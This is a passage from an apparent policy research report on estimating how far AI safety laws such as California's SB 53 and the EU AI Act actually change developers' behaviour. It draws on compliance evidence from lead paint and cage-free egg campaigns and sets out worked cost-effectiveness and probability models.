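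A published framework can give people false confidence. According to Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026), SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intent", while real safety requires verified compliance. If a hospital skipped tests it had planned to run on a model because the developer said it complied with California law, the law would have reduced the amount of testing. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues warn that statements of compliance on Hugging Face rarely give readers enough information to check them.

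A weak law could also make a stronger one less likely, because legislators can say that they have already dealt with the problem. ARI, which opposes using SB 53 as the national standard, quotes Governor Newsom as saying that it "does a little, not enough". The effect on future laws could outweigh the direct effect. If SB 53 were worth 5 points of reduced risk and a stronger law 40, the totals would be:

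SB 53 cuts the chance of a stronger law from 30% to 20%: 5 − (0.1 × 40) = 1 point
SB 53 raises it from 30% to 40%: 5 + (0.1 × 40) = 9 points

So far the evidence supports the second case. Illinois went further than California by requiring audits, and OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53. But the Hugging Face break-in may explain OpenAI's request better than SB 53 does. A weak federal law that overrode state laws would also change this assessment.

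### How researchers could measure the difference

The simplest design compares developers' behaviour before and after a law takes effect, but the result depends on the dates chosen. Comparing December 2025 with January 2026 would miss Anthropic's compliance framework and xAI's revision, because both came out before SB 53 applied. Comparing early 2025 with mid-2026 would include them, but also the start of the GPAI duties and several generations of models. Researchers also need a consistent measure. They could, for example, score the current frameworks against the criteria that Stelling and colleagues used in 2025. For smaller developers, researchers could use Hugging Face's dated history of changes to each project to check whether training-data summaries began to appear around August 2025 or August 2026, even from developers who never mentioned the AI Act.

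Comparing covered developers with uncovered ones helps to remove trends that affect everybody. If covered developers' average score rose from 50 to 62 and the others' from 30 to 37, the estimated effect would be:

(62 − 50) − (37 − 30) = 5 points

Comparing companies the law covers with those it doesn't works only if both groups would have improved equally without the law. The comparison would underestimate the law's effect if uncovered companies copied the covered ones, which Brookings thinks may happen as customers and investors come to expect safety reports from start-ups too.

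With so few companies, differences between them can easily hide the effect of a law. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, moved Meta up from sixth place to fourth and xAI down from fourth to seventh, although SB 53 applies to both. xAI had signed the safety chapter of the GPAI Code and Meta had refused. Mistral, which is based in the EU and signed the whole Code, came last. A change of management or strategy at one company is a more likely explanation for these results than that signing the Code makes a company less safe. Rankings also can't show general progress, because they would stay the same if every company improved by the same amount.

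Comparing individual duties may work better than comparing whole companies. Researchers could check whether Code signers did more about manipulation, which the Code covers and SB 53 does not, than about risks that both cover. They would need a baseline for each company. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides much of this by comparing a late draft of the Code with what leading companies were already doing or promising. Meta could serve as a partial comparison, since it still has duties under the AI Act.

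Researchers could also compare a model's release date, safeguards and documents inside and outside the EU. This would reveal changes that a developer made only for Europe. But if a developer ran a new test to satisfy the EU and then released the safer model worldwide, the comparison would show no difference, so it would miss the most valuable kind of change.

Regulators could get closer to an answer than any outsider. The AI Office can ask each developer which tests it added because of the Code and compare the reply with internal plans and test records from before the Commission published the Code in July 2025.

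## How do existing cost-effectiveness models allow for non-compliance?

For years, funders in global health and animal welfare have paid charities to campaign for new rules. To compare these campaigns with other programmes, such as distributing malaria nets, they have to guess how many companies will comply. Lead paint is the most useful case because two organisations have published a separate figure for compliance, and their guesses can be checked against later tests of paint bought in shops.

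### Malawi's unused paint standard

Lead paint sheds dust and flakes that young children swallow, and the lead permanently harms their brains. The Lead Exposure Elimination Project (LEEP), a charity founded in 2020, tests paint in poorer countries, presses governments to limit lead and enforce the limit, and helps manufacturers replace lead ingredients.

Malawi already had a mandatory standard on lead in paint, but the Malawi Bureau of Standards had never implemented it. Officials told LEEP (2021) that nobody had known local paint contained lead. LEEP tested the main brands in late 2020 and found high levels. The Bureau called the results a "wake-up call" and agreed to start monitoring. A funder who counted laws would have wrongly assumed that the standard was already protecting children, and wrongly given LEEP no credit because legislators had passed no new law.

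LEEP's model of the programme gave an 80% chance that the Bureau would follow through. It set compliance at 25% in the first year and 50% in the second, rising by four percentage points a year to reach 100% in year 15. LEEP guessed that without its tests Malawi would have acted eight years later, so it took credit for only those eight years. The result was $14 for each extra year of healthy life, or the equivalent in higher earnings. LEEP then changed one assumption at a time:

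| Assumption changed | Cost per year of healthy life |
|---|---|
| None | $14 |
| Compliance stays at 25% for a second year, then rises as before | $17 |
| Malawi would have acted 4 years later, not 8 | $21 |
| Malawi would have acted 12 years later | $12 |
| Paint causes 5% of children's lead poisoning, not 20% | $48 |
| Paint causes 35% of it | $7 |

Even the slower version is optimistic, with compliance reaching 97% by year 20, which makes compliance look like a minor worry here. If compliance stayed at 25% permanently, the cost would rise much further. The guess about what Malawi would have done anyway matters more than the modest change in compliance. The same baseline problem makes California's SB 53 hard to value.

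LEEP also counted the government's costs of $75,000 a year for eight years, but halved them, reasoning that the government would otherwise have spent the money on something less cost-effective. Counting them in full would raise the total cost by about 40%.

### What happens if compliance is not 50%

Founders Pledge, which advises donors, estimates in *Lead Exposure Elimination Project* that the charity of that name prevents one child's exposure to lead for every $1.66 it spends. An anonymous public spreadsheet gives $1.65 and lists "FP adjustments", so it is almost certainly the model behind that figure. It assumes that in every country, and in every year after a law passes, manufacturers with 50% of the market will comply. The notes describe the 50% figure as highly uncertain because, at the time, nobody had gone back to check compliance.

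The effect of that 50% depends on how fast people buy paint. The paint market grows by 5% a year, and owners repaint or replace 3.5% of homes a year. Manufacturers that ignore the law supply their share of the new demand with lead paint, while those that comply gradually cover old lead paint with safe paint. The number of children exposed therefore changes each year by:

(share not complying × 5%) − (share complying × 3.5%)

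At 50% compliance this comes to +0.75%, so exposure keeps rising, only more slowly than before. It starts to fall only when compliance passes about 59%. The formula reproduces the spreadsheet's results at 50%, and running it at 20% and 80% for the 15 countries in the total gives:

| Compliance | Yearly change in exposure | Children protected | Children protected, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +3.3% | 0.88 million | 1.51 million |
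| 50% | +0.75% | 2.28 million | 2.57 million |
| 80% | −1.8% | 2.81 million | 2.96 million |

The totals give less weight to children protected further in the future. The last column corrects an apparent mistake in the spreadsheet, which adds up 41 years of exposure with LEEP's programme but only 40 years without it. This understates the charity's effectiveness.

On the original arithmetic, the cost per child is $4.28 at 20% compliance and $1.34 at 80%. LEEP would be cheap at either figure. But a funder who scaled the 50% result in proportion to compliance would expect 3.65 million children at 80%, while the model gives 2.81 million. The model's figure is lower because Founders Pledge credits LEEP only with bringing each law forward by five years. If most manufacturers obey, exposure also falls quickly under the later law, so the head start prevents less harm.

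Founders Pledge also gives each programme in the total a chance of success between 48% and 83%, and takes 20% off the final result because it may have made mistakes in its own analysis. Keeping these discounts separate from compliance is helpful because a new test of paint should change the compliance figure but not the allowance for mistakes in the analysis.

The allowance for government costs is much less convincing. Founders Pledge assumes one official for every 50 million people, paid the country's average income. For Malawi that is $258 a year, compared with LEEP's $75,000. On that assumption, less than half of one official's time would be enough to get half of Malawi's paint industry to comply.

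### LEEP's newer model and the paint tests

LEEP (2024) replaced the Malawi calculation with a model of 13 country programmes. The model estimates a cost of $4.49 per year of healthy life or equivalent, with a 90% range from $0.78 to $12.93. It compares each country with what would have happened without LEEP, and it includes about $4 million in government and charity costs. For most countries, nobody yet knows when enforcement and compliance will begin, so LEEP's staff chose a best guess and a range for each. LEEP describes the results as mostly predictions.

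LEEP has also become more cautious in estimating how much sooner change happens because of its work. It assumes five years for Pakistan (*Pakistan Follow-up Paint Study Results*, 2025), compared with eight in the original Malawi model. LEEP says it is unsure how quickly manufacturers would have switched without its help.

Compliance is easier to check. In September 2023, LEEP and the Malawi Bureau of Standards bought 20 cans of paint in Blantyre, and a laboratory measured their lead content. LEEP's *Malawi follow-up study results* reports that the market share of brands selling lead paint fell from about 67% in 2021 to 24% in 2023. This is a 64% fall, compared with the 53% that LEEP's model had projected.

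The forecast was good, but all of the improvement in the lead paint share came from one company. Rainbow Paints, with about 45% of the market, removed the lead from its paint after LEEP contacted it. In a market with so few firms, the result can easily be 0% or 64% when a model predicts 53%. Frontier AI is just as concentrated, so a single compliance rate for all developers doesn't show how much depends on one or two of them.

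A later test in Malawi is harder to interpret. By 2025, brands with only 4% of the market were still using lead ingredients, according to LEEP's *2025 in Review* (2026). Yet brands with 48% of the market broke the legal limit, up from 35% in 2024, because two large manufacturers had contamination problems. Their paint was roughly 10 to 100 parts per million over the limit, whereas in 2021 manufacturers had exceeded it by thousands. Anyone who looked only at the breach rate would conclude that the law was failing, although most of the lead had gone. (The review also puts the share using lead ingredients in 2021 at 89%, not 67%, a reminder that these market shares are rough.)

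In Pakistan, the share of the oil-based paint market held by brands selling lead paint fell from 88% in 2021 to 41% in 2024, a relative fall of 53%. Most of the remaining 41% belongs to informal manufacturers, which have about 34% of the market. LEEP has yet to work with them. A repeat test in Ghana also found a fall of more than half.

The 50% guess in Founders Pledge's spreadsheet is somewhat below the results in Malawi and Pakistan, where manufacturers with 64% and 53% of the former lead paint market, respectively, had switched within about three years. Raising the figure to 60% would increase the number of children protected by about 10%. But Malawi and Pakistan are not a random sample. LEEP's *2025 paint program metrics by country* (2026) lists 42 programmes, of which three had government-reported enforcement and three had a repeat test showing a fall of over 50%, though none over 80%.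 Twelve of the countries had a regulation before LEEP arrived, and seven more have adopted one with its help.

LEEP has found that it can usually get manufacturers with half of the lead paint market to start changing their paint, but that getting to 80% is hard because small firms are difficult to reach. The 80% row is therefore optimistic for paint. It might suit frontier AI better, since the largest developers account for most of the risk and regulators know who they are.

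The tests also cannot separate the law's effect from that of LEEP's other work. The charity gives manufacturers free technical advice and helps them find suppliers of lead-free pigments. In Zimbabwe, a large manufacturer appears to have switched before the government adopted any regulation. The switch is good for children there, but a funder can't credit it to the law.

### Cage-free eggs

Animal charities often persuade companies to promise better conditions for chickens without a law requiring them. In 2019 the researcher Saulius Šimčikas estimated that each dollar spent winning such promises between 2005 and 2018 would affect 9 to 120 years of chicken life (Rethink Priorities, *Corporate campaigns affect 9 to 120 years of chicken life per dollar*).

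The estimate depends on a follow-through rate, the share of promised changes that companies actually make. For pledges to stop buying eggs from caged hens, Šimčikas used an average of 64% and a range of 48% to 84%. For pledges about chickens raised for meat, the average was only 24% and the range was 1% to 94%. The second range is very wide, but few companies had yet reached their deadlines, so the evidence didn't justify a narrower one.

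Companies have since kept more of their egg pledges than Šimčikas expected. The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of animal charities, tracks these pledges. Companies had fulfilled 92% of those due by 2024, up from 89% of those due by 2023 (Sarfas, 2025, *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%*). If 64% follow-through gives about 54 chicken-years per dollar, 92% would give about 78.

Some companies fulfilled their pledges late. According to a discussion under *89% of cage-free egg commitments with deadlines of 2023*, the fulfilment rate for pledges due by 2023 later rose from 89% to 93%. The opposite happened with European privacy law, where part of the early change in websites' behaviour soon disappeared. A first-year figure can therefore be too low or too high, which is a good reason to measure again.

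A funder should not simply put 92% into the model, though, because the rate counts companies rather than hens. A comment on *As of July 2025, 92% of cage-free egg commitments* points out that this would overstate progress if the companies that buy the most eggs did worse than the rest. If nine companies each bought 1 million eggs and kept their pledges, while a tenth bought 91 million and did not, the fulfilment rate would be 90% but only 9% of the eggs would be cage-free.

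Compliance estimates also depend on what counts as fulfilling a pledge. Open Wing Alliance (2026) announced that the travel retailer Lagardère had met its pledge in full, but Lagardère reported that only 62% of its egg supply in Asia was physically cage-free and that it had used egg credits for the first time. Credits let a company pay for cage-free production elsewhere. They can still help hens if the payment leads farmers to produce cage-free eggs they would not have produced anyway.

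It is harder still to say how much of the change the pledges caused. BriefGlance's *Cage-Free Divide* (2026), a news summary, reports that about 48% of American laying hens were cage-free by May 2026, up from 10% a decade earlier, and that 11 states had passed laws against producing or selling eggs from caged hens. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* warns that laws such as the EU's 2012 ban on battery cages may explain some corporate commitments. If state laws would have forced a quarter of the companies to switch anyway, only about 67 percentage points of a 92% fulfilment rate would be additional change.

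Even so, the egg pledges show that promises without legal penalties can work. LEEP's *Fact File* says voluntary controls on lead paint have limited effect because nobody can enforce them, but charities put pressure on egg buyers by tracking each company by name and campaigning against those that fell behind. AI developers have so far faced much weaker pressure of this kind, and their record on the White House and Seoul commitments was more mixed.

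### What funders put into a discount

Founders Pledge's spreadsheet is unusual in having a separate number for failure after enactment, while other discounts mostly cover something else. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, judged the next grant for farm animals to be about a fifth as cost-effective as the average in Šimčikas's analysis. That is a much larger cut than most compliance discounts, but it mainly reflects the difference between average and additional spending. Additional spending may achieve less because charities may have won the easiest campaigns first, as a comment on *Prioritising animal welfare over global health* explains. A funder who treated the one-fifth as a compliance rate and then applied another discount for diminishing returns would count diminishing returns twice.

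In the same discussion, Šimčikas described a newer, unpublished estimate of 65 chicken-years per dollar for reforms in 2019 and 2020, and about 2.5 times as many for 2016 to 2018. Both figures include laws as well as pledges. They fit the view that later campaigns achieve less per dollar, although outsiders can't check the calculation.

Estimates for advocacy also tend to give more attention to whether a government will adopt a policy than to how well the policy will work. One estimate, for example, gave a 55% chance that a year's work costing $208,000 would win a tax on sugary drinks. Critics found this implausibly high. Its defenders could point to case studies in which roughly 90% of such campaigns succeeded, but they acknowledged selection bias, since campaigners choose favourable countries and failed proposals often go unreported. Even a perfect estimate of the chance of adoption would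 not show how well the tax works once it is in place.

Securing compliance can also be expensive. A pessimistic version of the chicken calculation assumes that companies keep 46% of cage-free pledges and none of the meat-chicken pledges, and that the benefits last five years. It yields 3.4 chicken-years per dollar after counting the costs of campaigns, ballot measures and lobbying. Adding $200 million for compliance reduces that to 1.5. A funder that raises its compliance estimate because another charity will monitor companies should add that charity's budget to the cost.

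### Is there an equivalent for AI?

No published estimate of the value of AI governance work appears to include a separate compliance figure that later evidence could correct. Several sources supply parts of such an estimate. Wang and colleagues scored companies on the White House commitments, Stelling and colleagues scored safety frameworks, and Zhu traced how developers rewrote them. AGORA catalogues AI laws, and the Future of Life Institute's index grades companies. None of these sources puts a value on a law or a campaign.

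Leaving compliance out of a model usually amounts to setting it at 100%. *LEEP Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*, an outside check of the Malawi model's health benefits, assumed that no new lead paint would enter homes once the rules took effect. That was reasonable for a check on one part of the model, and several of its other assumptions were deliberately conservative. But a funder who used the result to value the whole programme would have had no compliance figure to update when the first shop tests arrived. Any AI estimate that multiplies the chance a law passes by the risk it would remove also lacks a separate compliance figure. The risk figure may already include some allowance for weak enforcement, but a reader can't tell how much.

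AI funders can also forecast compliance, measure what companies did and update the forecast. LEEP published its 53% projection before the 2023 test, so anyone could compare the two. A funder of AI policy could record now the share of 2028 frontier models it expects outside experts to test before release, then compare that with the actual share. Weighting each model by its estimated risk would avoid the problem of counting egg companies instead of hens. Malawi's contaminated paint is a reason to record how far a developer falls short as well, because releasing a dangerous model without tests is a riskier breach than publishing a safety report two days late.

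Compliance will be much harder to measure for AI rules than for lead paint limits. LEEP needed 20 cans of paint in Malawi and 119 for the main round of testing in Pakistan. It could buy them in ordinary shops without asking the manufacturers, and the laboratory compared the results with a fixed limit (90 parts per million in Pakistan). An outsider can buy access to a released AI model, but not to the versions a company uses internally or to the records of its safety tests. SB 53 also has no common limit, because developers set their own danger thresholds.

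Paint companies also had an easier choice than AI developers do. Lead-free ingredients of equal quality have existed for decades, and LEEP gives manufacturers free help to adopt them, so compliance may cost little once a company has changed its recipe. An AI developer that finds a dangerous capability may have to delay a product worth billions of dollars, and it will have to run new tests on its next model. So the fact that half of the paint market switched is weak evidence that half of AI developers would accept a costly delay.

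Finally, doctors can measure lead in children's blood. LEEP's *Fact File* cites several countries where average levels fell after governments restricted lead in petrol and paint, which supports the assumption that less lead in paint means less harm. There is no similar record linking developers' safety tests to fewer catastrophes, so even a funder who could measure compliance perfectly would still have to estimate separately how much risk each test removes.

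## How should a model estimate the probability that developers change behaviour?

A funder can split the value of a grant for an AI law into three estimates: how much the grant raised the chance that the law would pass, how much the law changes what developers do, and how much risk that change removes. Delay, weak enforcement and superficial compliance all reduce the middle estimate, which a funder can calculate as:

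expected behaviour change = f × Σ wᵢ(cᵢ − bᵢ)

Here f is the chance that the rule is in force when it matters, for example when a developer finishes training a dangerous model. The funder sorts developers into groups. Each group i has a share of the total risk (wᵢ), a rate of substantive compliance under the law (cᵢ) and a baseline rate without the law (bᵢ). Σ means the funder adds up the results for all the groups. Coverage needs no separate term, because developers outside the law's reach form a group whose compliance equals its baseline.

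### A worked example

Suppose that a law requires developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities and act on the results. All the inputs below are illustrative.

| Group | Share of risk (w) | Compliance (c) | Baseline (b) | w × (c − b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developers | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.105 |
| Second tier | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Developers the law doesn't cover | 0.1 | No change | No change | 0 |
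| Total | 1.0 | | | 0.165 |

If f is 0.8, the expected behaviour change is 0.8 × 0.165 = 0.13. A funder who ignored the baseline would get 0.8 × (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.58, more than four times as much. The second tier has a fifth of the risk but accounts for over a third of the change, because few of its members would have run the tests without the law.

Several combinations of delay and repeal could give an f of 0.8. For example, if a postponement loses 13% of the benefit, as in the earlier calculation for the EU's high-risk rules, and the law has a 92% chance of surviving, f is 0.87 × 0.92 ≈ 0.8.

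To value a grant, the funder multiplies the behaviour change by the other two estimates. Suppose that the grant raised the law's chance of passing from 40% to 50%, and that risk would fall by 100 points if every developer went from never running the tests to always running them and acting on the results:

Using the formula: 0.1 × 0.13 × 100 = 1.3 points
Ignoring the baseline: 0.1 × 0.58 × 100 = 5.8 points
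Assuming full obedience and no baseline: 0.1 × 1 × 100 = 10 points

The funder needs to check what the 100 points measure. Here they measure the benefit relative to a world in which nobody tests anything. Another researcher might estimate the benefit of moving the covered developers from their baseline to full compliance, which would be only 33.5 points (0.7 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.335). That figure already excludes the testing developers would have done anyway, so its enforcement discount should be 0.132 ÷ 0.335, or 0.39. Multiplying 33.5 by 0.13 would subtract the baseline twice.

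### Which input matters most?

The next table changes one input at a time by 0.1 and holds the others fixed. When a group's share of the risk changes, the uncovered developers' share changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

| Input | Starting value | Result if 0.1 lower | Result if 0.1 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' compliance | 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Leaders' baseline | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
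| Second tier's compliance | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Second tier's baseline | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Chance the rule is in force (f) | 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Leaders' share of the risk | 0.7 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Second tier's share of the risk | 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

The two figures for the leaders matter far more than the others. The leaders carry most of the risk, and the law's effect on them is a small difference between two large numbers, so a modest error in either number causes a large error in the result. For example, lowering the leaders' compliance from 0.9 to 0.8 cuts the total by 42%.

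The leaders' baseline deserves more research than their compliance. An auditor can eventually check how many developers comply but can't check the baseline, so an error of well over 0.1 is quite possible. The result would be 0.27 if the true baseline were 0.5, and 0.05 if it were 0.9.

The table exaggerates the problem in one respect, because a developer that would have tested its models anyway will very probably also comply. It is often better to estimate the share of the remaining gap that the law closes. In the example, the leaders' gap is 0.25 and the law reduces it by 0.15, or 60%. If the law always closes 60% of the gap, the result stays between 0.10 and 0.17 when the leaders' baseline changes by 0.1 in either direction. This approach also prevents the funder from accidentally entering a baseline above the compliance rate. Sometimes a law leads companies to do less, as may have happened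 with Microsoft's review schedule, but a funder should only assume this deliberately.

### How to set the compliance rate

A funder can start from a reference class and update it as evidence about AI developers comes in. The Beta distribution is a convenient tool for this. It describes a belief about an unknown rate with two numbers, which work like imaginary past cases. Someone whose belief is Beta(2,3) reasons as if two companies had complied and three had not, which gives an average of 0.4. Suppose that an auditor then examines ten developers and finds that seven comply in substance. The funder adds 7 to the first number and 3 to the second:

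Before the audit: 2 ÷ (2 + 3) = 0.4
After the audit: (2 + 7) ÷ (2 + 7 + 3 + 3) = 9 ÷ 15 = 0.6

The estimate falls between the old average and the 70% the auditor found. It is still imprecise, with a 90% chance that the true rate is between 39% and 79%.

The larger the two starting numbers, the more the funder trusts the reference class. Beta(20,30) also has an average of 0.4, but the same audit would raise it only to 0.45 (27 ÷ 60). Numbers that large make sense only if the past cases closely resemble frontier AI. Drug companies and New York employers differ from AI developers in too many ways for that, so small numbers are safer.

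The calculation also treats the ten developers as ten separate pieces of evidence, which they are not. They read the same guidance, face the same regulator and watch what their competitors get away with. If the AI Office dropped its first case, several of them might cut back their testing at once. A standard correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (n − 1) × r, where n is the number of cases and r is the correlation between them. With an invented correlation of 0.25, ten developers provide as much information as about three independent ones:

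10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.25) = 3.1
(2 + 0.7 × 3.1) ÷ (5 + 3.1) = 0.51

So the audit should raise the estimate from 0.4 to about 0.5, not 0.6. The 90% range is also wider, from about 0.25 to almost 0.8.

Most evidence will be weaker than an audit. Suppose that a funder gives a developer a 40% chance of complying in substance, and then the developer publishes a safety report. If 95% of compliant developers publish such a report and so do 70% of the others, the report raises the chance only to 48%:

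(0.4 × 0.95) ÷ (0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.7) = 0.48

A detailed account from an outside tester would be much stronger evidence of compliance. If 80% of compliant developers could produce one and only 10% of non-compliant developers could, the same calculation gives an 84% probability that a developer with such an account is compliant.

A funder with figures for individual developers should also avoid reading too much into each one. GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* describes the charity evaluator making this mistake. Its researchers averaged some very noisy tests of mosquitoes' resistance to insecticide separately for each country, and so cut the estimated benefit of bed nets by 59% in Chad but only 14% in neighbouring Nigeria. They concluded that most of the difference was probably noise and planned to correct it, for example by moving each country's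 figure towards the regional average. Similarly, the Hugging Face break-in would not by itself justify giving OpenAI a very low compliance rate and a quieter company a very high one, because OpenAI disclosed its incident and the quieter company may have had one without disclosing it.

### When political will affects several inputs

Multiplying f by an average compliance rate gives the right answer only if the two are unrelated. In practice, a government that cares about AI risk is more likely to keep a law and also more likely to pay people to enforce it. Suppose that with strong political will the law has a 0.9 chance of surviving and a compliance rate of 0.9, that with weak political will both figures are 0.2, and that the two situations are equally likely. Each figure then averages 0.55:

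Multiplying the averages: 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.30
Averaging the products: (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2) ÷ 2 = 0.43

The true probability is 0.43. The law mostly survives in the situation where developers obey it, and multiplying the averages doesn't account for this. With a third factor that is also either 0.9 or 0.2, multiplying the averages would give 0.17 instead of the true 0.37.

The error can also go in the other direction. If strict enforcement made companies lobby harder for repeal, survival might be 0.2 when compliance was 0.9, and 0.9 when compliance was 0.2, so the true product would be only 0.18 in either case. The baseline may also fall when political will collapses, because developers no longer expect new rules and may test less. A surviving law would then add the most when it is least likely to survive.

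*The Multiple Stage Fallacy* describes a forecast in which Nate Silver listed six things Donald Trump had to do to win the Republican nomination and gave each a 50% chance, which implies less than 2% overall. After Trump had got past four of them, the same reasoning still implied only 25%, while prediction markets gave 74%. Part of the problem was that each probability should have assumed success at the earlier stages, since a candidate who has survived four of them is probably stronger than he first looked. A single surprising result can't prove that a forecast was bad, but the advice to condition each step on the earlier ones is sound. The five steps after enactment, each with a four-in-five chance, give a total of one in three only if each four-in-five already assumes that the law got through the steps before it.

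*Economic Evaluation Results Are Substantially Affected by Parameter Input Correlation* notes that health economists seldom report how their models' inputs are correlated. It compares versions of one model with no correlation, partial correlation and perfect correlation. A funder can do the same with a model of an AI rule's effects. If all three versions lead to the same decision, the funder doesn't need to know the exact correlation.

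### A Monte Carlo version

A Monte Carlo simulation replaces each single number with a range and calculates the result thousands of times. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) describes the general method: each run draws one value from every range, following a rule about which inputs move together, and computes an outcome. For an AI law, a run could go like this:

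1. Draw a level of political will.
2. Draw f, the share of the leaders' gap that the law closes and the second tier's compliance from ranges that rise with political will.
3. Draw the baselines and the shares of risk.
4. Apply the formula and record the result.

Nine runs worked out by hand show what this adds. Suppose political will is equally likely to be weak, middling or strong. Respectively, the chance that the rule is in force is then 0.65, 0.8 or 0.95, the law closes 30%, 60% or 90% of the leaders' gap, and the second tier's compliance is 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. The leaders' baseline is equally likely to be 0.6, 0.75 or 0.9, regardless of political will. Everything else stays as before.

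| Political will | Leaders' baseline 0.6 | Leaders' baseline 0.75 | Leaders' baseline 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Middling | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Strong | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.15 |

The nine values average 0.14, slightly above the original 0.13 because political will raises several inputs together. Their range, from 0.03 to 0.33, is more informative than the average. A computer would fill in the values between these nine and calculate the chance that the law achieves almost nothing.

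*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), a paper on why humans have found no alien civilisations, argues that using a single number for each input amounts to claiming complete certainty about all of them. In its toy example, multiplying nine best guesses of 0.1 gives one in a billion. If each input could be anywhere between 0 and 0.2, the average product would be the same, but the typical product would be more than ten times smaller, because a few large values raise the average. The estimated average effect of an AI law can likewise depend on a small chance of a very large one.

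Ranges also affect how a funder should report cost. Suppose a $1 million grant produces a behaviour change of either 0.05 or 0.25, with equal chances. A full unit of change then costs either $20 million or $4 million, which averages $12 million. Yet dividing $1 million by the average effect of 0.15 gives $6.7 million. *Point estimates are fine for multiplication, lossy for division* explains that the average of a ratio differs from the ratio of the averages. The funder can avoid the problem by comparing grants on expected behaviour change per million dollars, which is 0.15 here.

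Running the model more times can't make up for a missing part of the formula. The question in *What are the theories of change behind SB53 and the RAISE act?* is whether these laws are mainly symbolic, useful in themselves or groundwork for stronger laws. The formula measures only how useful they are in themselves, so a funder who supported SB 53 as groundwork has to add its effect on the chance of a stronger law separately.

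### Common errors

Double discounting happens when a funder discounts for the same doubt twice. For example, the funder might set the second tier's compliance at 0.5 because the AI Office is small, then take another 30% off the total for weak enforcement. Founders Pledge's *A systematic framework for assessing discounts* recommends splitting discounts by cause when researchers apply the results of medical and economic trials. It separates doubts about whether a trial's result is correct from doubts about whether it would hold elsewhere. A model of AI rules could use separate discounts for repeal, non-compliance and errors in the analysis.

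Noah Haber, a critic of GiveWell, warned of the "optimiser's curse", in which a funder who compares many uncertain estimates and picks the highest often picks the one that errors have inflated most. He proposed ranking programmes by a pessimistic figure, such as the 20th percentile of a simulation. GiveWell replied that it already lowers doubtful inputs (it counts only 13% of the effect that one study found deworming had on adult income), so a pessimistic ranking would penalise uncertain programmes twice. In the nine runs above, the second-lowest result is about a third of the average, so this second penalty would cut the estimate by about two-thirds. GiveWell admits that it can't prove its method is better, because it almost never learns the true values. The average is the better guide for a funder who has already adjusted every input.

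Using one factor for a whole statute causes larger errors. Invented figures for three of SB 53's duties might be:

| Duty | Value if all risk moved from no compliance to full compliance | c − b | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | 10 points | 0.98 − 0.93 = 0.05 | 0.5 points |
| Follow it | 60 points | 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1 | 6 points |
| Report on internal use | 30 points | 0.7 − 0.05 = 0.65 | 19.5 points |

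The total is 26 points. A funder who applied the 98% publication rate to the whole law would get 98 points, and one who applied 0.05 throughout, because hardly any developer published because of the law, would get 5. The duties also differ in how easily the state can enforce them. ARI argues that without outside audits SB 53 may be enforced only in "fairly egregious cases", which is a good reason to set compliance lower for following a framework than for publishing one. More than 180 organisations had signed the EU code on labelling AI-generated content by early August 2026, Help Net Security reports, compared with a couple of dozen for the GPAI Code. The two codes concern different sets of companies, so the counts are a poor measure of relative enthusiasm, but they suggest that a funder should not apply a figure from one part of the AI Act to another.

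An absence of fines also does not show that developers are failing to comply. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 50% chance that the AI Office is a serious enforcer. Even a serious enforcer would have perhaps a 97% chance of imposing no fine in its first four months, and a weak one would have a 100% chance. Seeing no fine in that period therefore lowers the probability that the Office is serious only from 50% to 49%. A longer period without fines is stronger evidence. If a serious enforcer had a 30% chance of imposing no fine by August 2029 and a weak one had a 90% chance, three years without a fine would lower the probability to 25%.

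Regulators can also change behaviour without fines. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema, an executive at the software company Veeam, expects orders to correct problems to outnumber large fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system until it complies could hurt a company more than a fine. This is one executive's prediction, but the EU's privacy law began in a similar way. However, Soares reports that the campaigners who wrote to the Commission before August argued that the AI Act will not be credible unless regulators eventually use penalties where appropriate.

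False precision makes an estimate look better founded than it is. The campaign group ControlAI published a fundraising post, *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* (artificial superintelligence). A footnote lists six barriers to an international ban but says that the probabilities come mostly from "gut feeling". Commenters complained that the title presented a guess as a forecast, and ControlAI changed it. One author explained that two of them had separately arrived at about 10%. That author had started by giving each barrier a probability but stopped because adding more barriers tends to lower the overall probability, whether or not the plan has become harder.

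The author's worry was reasonable. A 10% chance of passing six barriers implies about a 68% chance of passing each one, and a seventh barrier with the same odds would cut the total to 7%. But dropping the list would make the weak step harder to find. A funder can keep the steps, group the ones that depend on each other, and round the result. For the worked example, "about 0.1, and probably between 0.03 and 0.3" reflects the uncertainty better than 0.132.

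### What should change the estimate?

A funder who decides in advance what evidence would change the estimate is less likely to explain away bad news. The table lists events that an outsider can check.

| By when | What to check | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January 2027 | Has the Commission opened formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic? | Leaders' compliance |
| 2 August 2027 | How many of the 30 or more companies that received copyright questions have published a training-data summary? | Second tier's formal compliance |
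| 2 August 2027 | Has the AI Office ordered an evaluation of a model or required a developer to correct something? | Both groups' compliance |
| 2 December 2027 | Have the high-risk rules started on time, with standards in place? | f for those rules |
| 31 December 2027 | Has Congress overridden state AI laws? | f for SB 53 |
| 31 December 2027 | Has California published its first incident report or sought a penalty under SB 53? | Leaders' compliance |
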